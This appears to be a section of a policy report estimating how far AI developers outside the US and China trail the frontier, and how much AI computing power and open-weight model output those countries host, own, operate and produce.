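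These averages cover every day in the period, including the long waits between releases. The tables above show the lag on the day a model came out, when its developer is least far behind. After that, the lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model.

A fair comparison therefore needs a daily average for third countries too. With the one-point rule and Epoch's September table, the average lag from 24 July 2024, when Mistral Large 2 became the first third-country model to pass GPT-4, to 1 September 2026 is about seven months for China and about 13 months for third countries. The third-country lag peaked at 22 months, just before Mistral released Medium 3.5. The table omits some models that might have shortened the third-country lag, such as Mistral Large 3, so the 13-month average may be too high.

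### The leading third-country models since 2023

The next table lists leading third-country models in order of release. Each lag is the time since the first frontier model reached the same score. The table also shows the best Chinese score as of each model's release date.

| Model | Country | Released | ECI | Best Chinese ECI then | Points below the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | September 2023 | 111.7 | 102.6 | 14.5 | at least 6 months |
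| Mixtral 8x7B | France | December 2023 | 118.0 | 117.0 | 8.2 | 9 months |
| Mistral Large | France | February 2024 | 121.0 | 117.0 | 5.2 | 11 months |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | July 2024 | 127.5 | 125.3 | 2.5 | 3 months |
| Mistral Large 2 (update) | France | November 2024 | 128.8 | 129.1 | 7.9 | 6 months |
| Mistral Medium 3 | France | May 2025 | 135.3 | 139.7 | 11.7 | 8 months |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | December 2025 | no score | | | unknown |
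| K-EXAONE | South Korea | January 2026 | no score | | | unknown |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | April 2026 | 142.5 | 151.0 | 19.2 | 16 months |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | August 2026 | no score | | | roughly 8 to 12 months |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | October 2026 | no score | | | roughly 8 months |

Falcon 180B came from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. Its lag is a minimum because Epoch's table leaves out models released before 2023. GPT-4 is the first model in the table to pass Falcon's score, but OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and a June 2023 version of it scores slightly higher than Falcon. The best third-country model at the time was arguably Stable Beluga 2, which scores 116.8 and came from the London company Stability AI. But Stability AI made it by further training Meta's Llama 2, so its score is little evidence of what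 a British company could build alone.

Between September 2023 and July 2024, third countries narrowed their gap to the frontier in points. Three weeks after Falcon 180B, Mistral released a model that matched its score with only 7 billion parameters. Mistral's best score rose 16 points in the ten months from that model to Mistral Large 2, or about 19 points a year, while the frontier rose by 6. The lag in months still grew at first, because every model before Large 2 scored below GPT-4, which kept getting older.

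Of the third-country models in the table, Mistral Large 2 came closest to the frontier. Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, quotes the company's claim that the model performed on par with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B. The ECI scores broadly support this, with Large 2 a point above Claude 3 Opus and less than two points below the other two. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train Large 2, the same as its estimate for GPT-4.

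At that point, Mistral was also ahead of every Chinese developer in the table. Alibaba's best model, Qwen2-72B, scored two points lower, and no Chinese model passed Large 2 until Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024. The intervals overlap, so Mistral's lead over China is not certain, but France and China were clearly close in mid-2024. By April 2026, they clearly no longer were. Medium 3.5, released that month, scored 8.5 points below the best Chinese model, and a Chinese model had reached Medium 3.5's score nine months earlier.

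Mistral fell behind because its progress slowed while the frontier's sped up. From Large 2 to Medium 3.5, its best score rose by about 8.5 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. Some of this slowdown may come from gaps in the data, since Medium 3 and Medium 3.5 belong to Mistral's middle size class and Epoch's table has no score for Large 3, which might have done better.

### Has the gap narrowed again?

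It probably has, but the evidence is indirect. Motif 3 and Mistral Large 4 have scores on the Artificial Analysis index, and some models ranked near them also have ECI scores.

In August, Motif 3 ranked above Thinking Machines' Inkling and three points below DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. Inkling scores 148.7 on the ECI and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scores 154.4. If Motif 3 belongs between them, the frontier passed its level between August and December 2025, and Motif 3 was eight to 12 months behind.

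On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Mistral Large 4 scores three points above DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and eight below Qwen3.8 Max. Those two models have ECI scores of 155.2 and 156.4, respectively. The frontier reached that range in February and March 2026, about eight months before Large 4 came out.

Both estimates could easily be off by a few months. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 by three points on the Artificial Analysis index in August but scores two points lower on the ECI. If Large 4's real ECI score were three points below the estimate, its lag would be about 11 months. scaling01 tried a more careful conversion for Kimi K3, fitting a curve to models scored on both indexes. The result was an ECI score of 158.3, close to the 157.3 that Epoch later published, but the 80% interval ran from 154.5 to 162.0.

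Even with errors of that size, Motif 3 and Large 4 look closer to the frontier than Medium 3.5 was. Both may fall within this report's 12-month limit for frontier-adjacent models, which Medium 3.5 missed. A gain of about 13 points in six months would be surprisingly quick for Mistral, but Large 4 is in a bigger size class than Medium 3.5.

The series is too thin to support a precise trend. Every scored model in it from December 2023 to April 2026 comes from Mistral, so it mostly describes that company's progress. No scored model improved on Medium 3 until Medium 3.5, almost a year later. Epoch's May table lists two models from the Canadian company Cohere, Command R+ and Command A, but without ECI scores. K-EXAONE has a score on the Artificial Analysis index, but it can't be converted into a lag without dated scores for frontier models on the same version of the index.

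The evidence is strongest for the widening of the gap from 2.5 points in July 2024 to 19 in April 2026. The gap also clearly narrowed in points before July 2024, but whether it narrowed in months is not clear. It has probably narrowed again since April 2026, but direct ECI scores are needed to confirm this.

### Public tests may make the lag look too short

By mid-2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on nine benchmarks whose questions are public, and eight to ten months behind on eight whose questions are private. These figures are based on the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each of a series of score thresholds, usually set every five percentage points. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

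The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests or train them on data that contains the questions, but some of the difference could come from how researchers run private tests. To keep the questions secret, researchers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty setup at the host can lower a model's score.

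This matters for third countries because several of their leading models, including Mistral Large 2, are open-weight, and the ECI draws on public benchmarks as well as private ones. If Mistral and Motif tune their models as much as the Chinese developers seem to, the lags above are too short. An extra four months would put Medium 3.5 about 20 months behind and move Large 4 from eight months to 12, the limit for a frontier-adjacent model. No comparable public and private breakdown exists for third-country models alone, so the size of the correction is a guess. Because the estimates for Motif 3 and Large 4 rely on the ECI scores of Chinese models, they would be affected even if Motif and Mistral did no such tuning.

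Release dates can also misstate the lag, because companies sometimes use a model internally long before releasing it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161, which no publicly released model reached until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in late April. The frontier inside the leading companies was therefore about two months ahead of the public one that spring. Third-country developers are further behind than the public dates suggest, unless they hold back their own models for as long.

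## How much AI computing power lies in other countries, and who controls it?

Countries other than the United States and China host roughly 18% of the world's AI computing power. Companies from those countries own at most about 13% of it and probably operate less than 8%. How much their AI developers use is unknown.

The figures differ because each count can assign the same chip to a different country. Nscale, a cloud company based in London, has committed to supply Microsoft with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Suppose Nscale puts some of them in Norway, and Microsoft rents them to an AI developer in Japan. The host country is Norway, the owner is British, the operator selling the cloud service is American, and the user is Japanese. The governments of all four countries would have some control over those chips.

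| Chips counted by | United States | China | Third countries | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host country | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 2022 to 2026 |
| Operator | 82% to 87% | about 10% | 3% to 8% | host shares as above, operators to September 2024 |
| Owner | at least 79% | about 8% | at most 13% | end of 2025 |
| User | about 38% for the five largest developers | unknown | unknown | end of 2025 |

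The operator row is the least certain, because it combines datasets from different years and many data centres have no publicly known operator.

### Host countries

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI computing power acquired since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so customs records can show where the chips go next. Epoch AI combines these records with data on the chips China makes for itself. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so 18% would be around 3.6 million, about twice what OpenAI was using at the time.

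Third countries' share of AI computing power seems to be shrinking. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States got 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China and third countries together got the other 22%, compared with 28% over the whole period since 2022. If China's share stayed near 10%, third countries got about 12%.

A country's share of the world's AI chips can fall even as it gains many more chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate held for three years, a country that kept the same share would end up with about 36 times as much capacity.

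Epoch AI's older estimate of third countries' share is lower, at about 10%. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI clusters and China had 15%, which left about 10% for everyone else. The data come from a list of AI supercomputers that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also found that Britain, Germany and Japan, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI.

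The difference between 10% and 18% is not evidence of growth, because the two figures come from different methods. A list of clusters includes only the ones researchers can find, while customs records also cover chips in smaller or unannounced data centres. The list is incomplete for China too. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as minimums because so little information is public.

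Customs records have a different weakness, because chips can move to another country after they arrive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. If the customs method counted all 660,000 in third countries, its 18% estimate of those countries' share would be about three percentage points too high.

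The split between individual countries is much less certain. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG, gives the European Union less than 5% and all other third countries together 5%. But its American and Chinese shares are the same as Epoch's from May 2025, so it probably also understates what third countries host. Counts of data centres are easier to find but less useful. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but it includes data centres of any size, whether or not they do AI work.

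### The largest sites, running and planned

Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, tracks large groups of Nvidia chips and records whether they are running, being installed or only announced. The next table lists some of the largest in Europe, the Gulf and Asia on 1 July 2026. The H100-equivalent figures assume that each Nvidia Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s, the ratio in Epoch AI's estimate for a data centre in Abilene, Texas. They also assume that each of JUPITER's older chips equals one H100.

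| Site or programme | Country | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno (Mistral AI) | France | 13,800 | 35,000 | running |
| Munich Industrial AI Cloud (Deutsche Telekom) | Germany | 10,000 | 25,000 | running |
| JUPITER Booster (public supercomputer) | Germany | 23,536 | 24,000 | running |
| SoftBank | Japan | 4,000 | 10,000 | running |
| Naver Cloud | South Korea | 4,000 | 10,000 | running |
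| E2E Networks | India | 1,024 | 2,600 | running |
| Haein (SK Telecom) | South Korea | about 1,000 | 2,500 | running |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | up to 600,000 | 1,500,000 | installing or announced |
| National Blackwell programme | South Korea | 260,000 | 650,000 | installing or announced |
| Stargate Norway | Norway | 100,000 | 250,000 | announced |

The seven running sites have a total of about 108,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, a single data centre that xAI built in Memphis, has about 300,000. The three planned programmes would have 2.4 million, or 22 times as many as the running sites, if their backers built all of them.

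Some of these plans may take years or never happen. Air Street Press tracks chips from Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell line worldwide, and in July just under 5% of them were running and about 80% had only been announced. The Naver and SK Telecom sites in South Korea have about 5,000 Blackwell chips between them, while the national programme is for 260,000. The Saudi plan is the largest of the three. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

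Europe's total is also small today. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts will have about 2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity by the end of 2026. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 GW a year earlier. The projection for 2031 is almost 21 GW, assuming that companies and governments complete most of what they have announced. Most of the current capacity is in the Nordic countries, but in 2031 France would have 37% of the total, and Norway and Germany 9% each. Even this growth, roughly 60% a year, would be slow by the industry's standards. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, and has signed contracts for 26 GW.

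Lists of large sites miss most of the world's chips. Epoch AI's list of more than 60 huge data centres, finished or under construction in July 2026, represented only about 27% of deployed AI computing power, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Such lists miss even more in third countries, where the seven running sites in the table account for about 3% of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents that the customs data imply. Much of the rest is probably in data centres run by American cloud companies, since they often build abroad.

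### Who operates the data centres?

The main evidence on data-centre operators comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, in which Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 projects outside the United States. Between April and September 2024, they searched for projects in 193 countries and found some in 123. For each country, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about "sovereign compute projects", then checked the sources themselves. If Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases.

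A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. The projects, which include planned as well as existing data centres, have a recorded value of $360 billion.

Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for capacity. They assumed that a project costing twice as much has twice the computing power. This is better than counting a small government server room and a giant cloud campus as one project each, but construction costs vary between countries, large buyers get discounts, and many projects never publish a price.

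| Operator | All projects | Value of all projects | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran less than a fifth of the projects, but those projects made up almost half of the total value. American companies' share was even higher among projects that sources described as involving AI.

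The American share is very uncertain because some projects have no identified operator. American companies account for 48% of the value if they run none of these projects and 84% if they run all of them. For AI projects, the range is 56% to 81%. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for 75% of the value, both overall and for AI projects.

Foreign companies operate about 49% of the value, counting the American share and the 1% that Chinese companies operate outside China. Richardson and colleagues give a figure of about 53%, but that includes the whole Chinese share, most of which consists of data centres in China itself.

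American and Chinese operators seldom work in the same countries. American companies were the only source of operator-linked investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. Both were present in only five: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the researchers found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

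The researchers use these results to estimate how much of the world's computing power the US government could reach, either because it is in the United States or because its operator is American. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimates that 54% of capacity is in the United States. The researchers add the 48% of remaining capacity that is American-operated, which brings the total to 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76). Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead raises the total to 80%.

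But Synergy's estimate covers large data centres of all kinds, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States than other computers are. Applying the American operators' share to chips in China also makes little sense. Using Epoch AI's host shares and counting American operators only in third countries gives 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or about 82%. This rises to 87% if all the unidentified operators are American. Computing power in third countries that neither American nor Chinese companies operate is then 3% to 8% of the world total.

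That range could soon be out of date. The review predates the announcements of HUMAIN, Stargate Norway and South Korea's national programme. If South Korean and Saudi companies build and run what they have planned, domestic operators could have a much larger share. But about 12% of the 775 projects had already met setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. The rate was 30% in Malaysia, 25% in France, 18% in Japan and 10% in India.

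### Who owns the chips?

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The five companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

Epoch AI builds this estimate mostly from Nvidia's sales, since Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that revenue between the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. It credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they design themselves, and assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers.

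Hyperscalers' share of chips is slightly larger than their share of revenue, because the largest buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers buy a fraction h of the chips at a discount d, they get (1 − hd) / (1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as all buyers combined. If h is one half and the discount is 5% to 10%, their share of chips is 1.03 to 1.06 times their share of revenue.

Companies outside the United States and China own at most the 29% of AI computing power that the hyperscalers do not. Epoch has no full breakdown of that 29%, but its estimates for several other owners narrow it down. The shares in the next table assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

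| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five American hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave (American cloud company) | 852,000 | 4% |
| Chinese buyers, smuggled chips | 660,000 | 3% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 120,000 | less than 1% |
| Everyone else | about 2.6 million | about 13% |

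The last row is an upper limit on the share that third-country companies own. This limit would be 15% with the lowest estimate of smuggling and 8% with the highest. The true share must be lower, because the row also includes smaller American cloud companies such as Lambda, American businesses that buy their own chips, and the US national laboratories.

Nvidia's sales suggest that third-country companies own a good part of this remainder. In 2025, 15% of its data-centre revenue came from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects to build up the AI capacity of countries other than the United States. Nvidia says the main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Because Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of all AI computing power, that share of its revenue corresponds to roughly 9% of the capacity added that year. Governments usually promote these projects,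 but companies own most of them. The estimate is rough because "sovereign AI" is a marketing term with no clear definition.

Third countries therefore probably host more chips than they own. If they host 18% of the world's computing power and own at most 13%, American or Chinese companies own at least five percentage points of what they host. That figure is higher if third-country companies keep some of their chips in the United States.

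No separate trend data are available for third-country owners. The combined share of all owners other than the five hyperscalers, including those in China, fell from 37% to 29% between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Assuming the average growth rate since 2022, their capacity still grew about sixfold over that period. The decline may have paused, since Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

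The country where a company is registered may reveal little about who controls it. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS (2026), an American research nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Others have alleged that Megaspeed's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it ordered. Its chips could therefore count as Singaporean or Chinese, depending on who controls the company and where the chips went.

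### Who uses the computing power?

AI developers often use chips they do not own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, and Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with the company's advertising systems and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025 to research, train and run their models.

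| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the most certain, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses. Epoch estimates the number of chips from that power, using the specifications of Nvidia's hardware. The interval for Google DeepMind is very wide because Google does not say how it divides its chips between research and other work.

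The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working capacity at that time was 16 million, allowing for the months it takes to install chips after they are sold. The five developers' share was therefore about 38%. If installation took longer than Epoch assumes, the share would be higher, but it was probably still under half.

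These figures depend as much as the capability figures do on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. If it does, about a quarter of the five developers' computing power, or 10% of the world's working capacity, is used by a developer outside the United States and China. But Google owns most of those chips and decides how many DeepMind gets.

Epoch AI (2026) says it started with American developers because it knows them best. It has not yet published estimates for developers in China or third countries, unless Google DeepMind counts as a third-country developer. Available evidence suggests that other third-country developers use very little computing power. Mistral's Bruno site has about 2% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, although Mistral may also rent chips elsewhere. In Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account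 for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models.

More than half of the world's AI computing power goes to uses that Epoch has not broken down. These probably include the work of smaller AI developers, companies' use of open-weight models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Some of the users are certainly from third countries, but many are American or Chinese.

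Chips can also be used from another country. Some Chinese companies reportedly rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which US export rules still allowed in early 2026. Part of the 18% that third countries host therefore serves Chinese developers, but the owner and host figures do not show how much.

The leading American developers may soon leave a smaller share of the world's AI computing power for everyone else. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and increase their share by a third each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

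### What can a government order its companies to do abroad?

Under international law, a government can usually regulate what happens on its territory. This territorial principle gives a host country the most obvious claim over a data centre. The nationality principle gives a government a claim over its citizens and companies abroad. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Sweden, Sweden can regulate it because it is on Swedish territory, and the United States can regulate it because Microsoft is an American company.

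The United States and China already use their legal power over companies to obtain data stored abroad. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US companies to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, wherever the data is stored. Chinese laws also require companies to provide data held abroad. Richardson and colleagues call a company subject to such laws a "jurisdictional hook" because its home government can use it to reach a foreign data centre.

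A government could use the same approach to regulate AI developers by requiring operators to record who rents large amounts of computing power, check whether customers' use matches what they declared, and stop serving customers that break the rules. But a law that compels a company to hand over data does not automatically let a government order a halt to a training run, which would probably require new legislation or another legal power.

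A legal claim also does not guarantee control. The host government might forbid the operator to obey the other government, which would force the operator to break one country's law or the other's. Because the company operates on its territory, the host government can fine it, prosecute local staff or take over the building. Which government prevails depends on what each can do to the company, how far the company cooperates, and whether the two governments have an agreement.

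Richardson and colleagues therefore expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host countries, as it has done over data since the CLOUD Act. A host that expected such orders could also prepare for them by requiring a local company to run its most important data centres. But American companies run most of the large AI sites abroad whose operator is known, and a local replacement may be less capable.

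In the 775-project review, American companies operate at least 56% of AI projects outside the United States by value, while the Chinese share rounds to zero. Chinese companies therefore give their government almost no control over AI data centres in third countries. However, the review may have missed some Chinese projects because public information about them is scarce.

The United States can still control chip exports to data centres that no American company runs. Every AI project in the review for which chip information was available used American-designed chips. But export controls work best before a sale. Once the chips are in a Korean or Indian company's data centre, the US government can block the next shipment, but it needs the owner's or host government's cooperation to control how the chips already delivered are used.

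## How much open-weight output comes from other countries?

Countries other than the United States and China probably have one of the ten most capable open-weight models in late 2026. Their share of recent downloads is between 6% and 21%, depending on which models one counts and how one treats repeat downloads. Those percentages exclude models published by individuals and online communities, which have no recorded country.

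Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a company that runs the main website where developers publish open-weight models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the site had more than 2 million public models in 2025.

### Counting releases

There seems to be no published count of open-weight releases by country, and one would not be very useful, because about half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads and large companies publish many versions of the same model. Alibaba had released more than 460 open models by August 2026, according to Rai (2026). A company in Seoul that released a single model as good as Alibaba's best would add only one to South Korea's total.

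Counting developers avoids this problem but requires deciding which developers to include. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models and sorts 24 developers by region. Thirteen are Chinese, nine are American and two are European: Mistral AI and Hugging Face itself, which makes the SmolLM family of small models.

This list understates the role of third countries. It has no category for South Korea, Canada or the United Arab Emirates, and it counts AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, as American. But Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so classifying developers strictly by headquarters would leave Mistral as the only European developer on the list.

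Other countries have a larger role in Hugging Face's list of trending models, which measures attention. The company says France and South Korea are competitive in popular new models, and three South Korean models were trending at the same time in February 2026.

### How the largest study counts downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of downloads. It covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, using internal logs from Hugging Face, where several of the researchers work.

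Raw download counts are misleading because software often downloads models automatically. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, fetches a small 2022 model called OPT-125M as part of its own automatic tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. The researchers apply three filters to reduce the effect of such downloads:

- They count at most one download per user, per model, per day.
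- They drop models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This removes more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads.
- They count a download only if the model is less than a year old, since automatic downloads make up much of the traffic for older models.

A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* tests the one-year limit. With no limit, language and image models from before 2023 make up a much larger share of the total. With a six-month limit, the main trends stay the same but become sharper.

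The researchers assign each organisation to the country of its headquarters. They do not assign a country to groups that exist mainly online, or to individuals, whose privacy they want to protect.

Counting downloads by country also requires deciding who gets credit for a derived model, meaning one made by altering another model. Suppose a student compresses one of Alibaba's Qwen models to fit on a laptop, and 10,000 people download the compressed copy. One method credits those downloads to the student, while the other traces the copy back through its listed parents to the original model and credits them to Alibaba.

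The study's country rankings appear to assign downloads to the uploader's country, while its charts of national shares over time assign them to the original developer's. Germany has only 0.4% of recent downloads in the rankings, but Longpre and colleagues describe it as a prominent contributor in the charts. The likely reason for the difference is Black Forest Labs, a German company whose image models many other people adapt.

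### What share do third countries have?

The next table gives the study's download rankings for the whole period and for just the models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

| Origin of the model | Whole period | Models from the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
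| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Finland and Japan | 0.8% | not listed |
| Singapore and Switzerland | not listed | 0.4% |
| Individuals | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International and online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Not listed | 2.4% | 0.7% |

In the latest year, models from China and the United States together had 32.9% of all downloads, and models from the other listed countries had 8.8%. Models from individuals and from international or online groups had 57.6%. Among downloads with a listed country, the other countries' share was therefore 8.8 / (8.8 + 32.9), or about 21%. For the whole period, the same calculation gives 13.8 / (13.8 + 33.8), or 29%.

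The 21% figure is the better estimate only if the models whose country is unknown come from the same mix of countries as the rest, and nobody knows whether they do. If all of them came from third countries, the third-country share would be about two thirds.

However, much of the unassigned group consists of repackaged models. LM Studio Community, Comfy and MLX Community, which mostly convert other developers' models into formats that make them easier to run, received over 22% of the latest year's downloads. Crediting the original developers would probably move most of those downloads to China and the United States, although German image models would gain too.

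### Is the third-country share falling?

The 29% figure covers the whole period, including the latest year, so it already contains part of any recent change, and the drop to 21% is not a clean before-and-after comparison. Models released in the latest year also had less time to collect downloads. A model from September 2024 had almost a year, but one from July 2025 had only a few weeks. A country whose developers released their best models in the summer would therefore get a low share.

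The group without a country also grew, from 50% to 58% of downloads. If French developers published more of their work under their own names, France's share would fall even if its output did not.

A single uploader can also change a country's share. India's rise from 0.9% to 3.4% seems to come almost entirely from strangerzonehf, a group that publishes add-ons for image models and has 3.4% of the latest year's downloads. Similarly, the developer listed as "stable-diffusion" has 3.6%, the same as the United Kingdom's total. Stable Diffusion is a family of image models associated with the London company Stability AI.

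If these matches are correct, two publishers of image models account for 7.0 of the 8.8 percentage points. Without them, third countries would have about 5% of the downloads with a listed country. That total still includes Chinese and American image models, so third countries' share of downloads for other kinds of model is probably somewhat higher than 5%.

### Why these downloads reveal little about the frontier

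An image model can draw very well and still be unable to write a program or plan an experiment. Add-ons are even weaker evidence of near-frontier capability. The most common kind, an adapter, is a small set of extra parameters that changes how an existing model behaves, for instance by making its pictures look like watercolours. Someone can train an adapter on a single chip in a few hours because another developer has already trained the main model.

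Longpre and colleagues looked more closely at 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. In 2025, models that generate text received only 20% of this group's downloads. Models that generate images received 23%, and another 23% went to models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search engines.

Most of the downloaded models are also tiny. The median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 1.1 trillion, about 2,700 times as many.

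The researchers warn against treating a country's download share as a measure of its geopolitical strength. A count limited to language models is more useful for judging who could build a model near the frontier.

### Language models alone

Lambert and Brand exclude image generators and search models. They count downloads from November 2023, and their regional totals cover only the United States, China and Europe.

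| Region | Total by March 2025 | Total by March 2026 | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 1,053 million |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 546 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 98 million |
| European share | 19% | 8% | 6% |

The combined user total for Mistral and the other European developer grew 2.5-fold in a year, but the Chinese total grew almost twelvefold. The 6% in the last column is the best guide to the recent position, because the cumulative totals still include Mistral's early success.

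Developers around the world built on Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B in late 2023, and Europe's share of new derived models peaked at 58% in January 2024. By February 2026, Europe's share had fallen to 4%, and China's was 70%. These counts exclude copies that were only converted to another format.

Adding the missing countries would raise the third-country share, but probably not by much. Cohere, LG AI Research and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute have no model among the ten most downloaded in any of the size classes that Lambert and Brand list for May 2026. The next table shows the European models that appear in those lists.

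| Size of model (parameters) | European models in the top ten | Their downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | SmolLM2-135M | 13 million |
| 1 to 5 billion | none | |
| 7 to 9 billion | two versions of Mistral 7B | 90 million |
| 10 to 50 billion | Mixtral 8x7B | 21 million |
| 50 to 100 billion | none | |
| 100 to 250 billion | two versions each of Mixtral 8x22B and Mistral Large 2 | 21 million |
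| Over 250 billion | none | |

Eight of the 70 places are European, and seven of those belong to Mistral. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024. Older models have had longer to collect downloads, but this only partly explains the absence of newer European models, since the top ten for the largest size class includes three Chinese models from 2026. That class matters most for frontier capability, and its top ten includes no models from outside the United States and China.

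### Why the download counts disagree

The Longpre study's public dashboard shows a much smaller share for third countries than the study does. In the dashboard's 2025 figures, which The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces, China has 44.2% of downloads, the United States has 27.9%, and Britain, Germany, Switzerland, France, Israel and Spain together have 6.5%. That 6.5% is about 8% of the downloads with a listed country, compared with 21% in the study.

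The periods differ slightly, but the main reason is probably that the dashboard counts repeat downloads by the same user. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, explain that a user may download a model again to reuse it or to inflate its count. They report that small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family had more than 750 million downloads in 2025. The six third countries had about 400 million combined.

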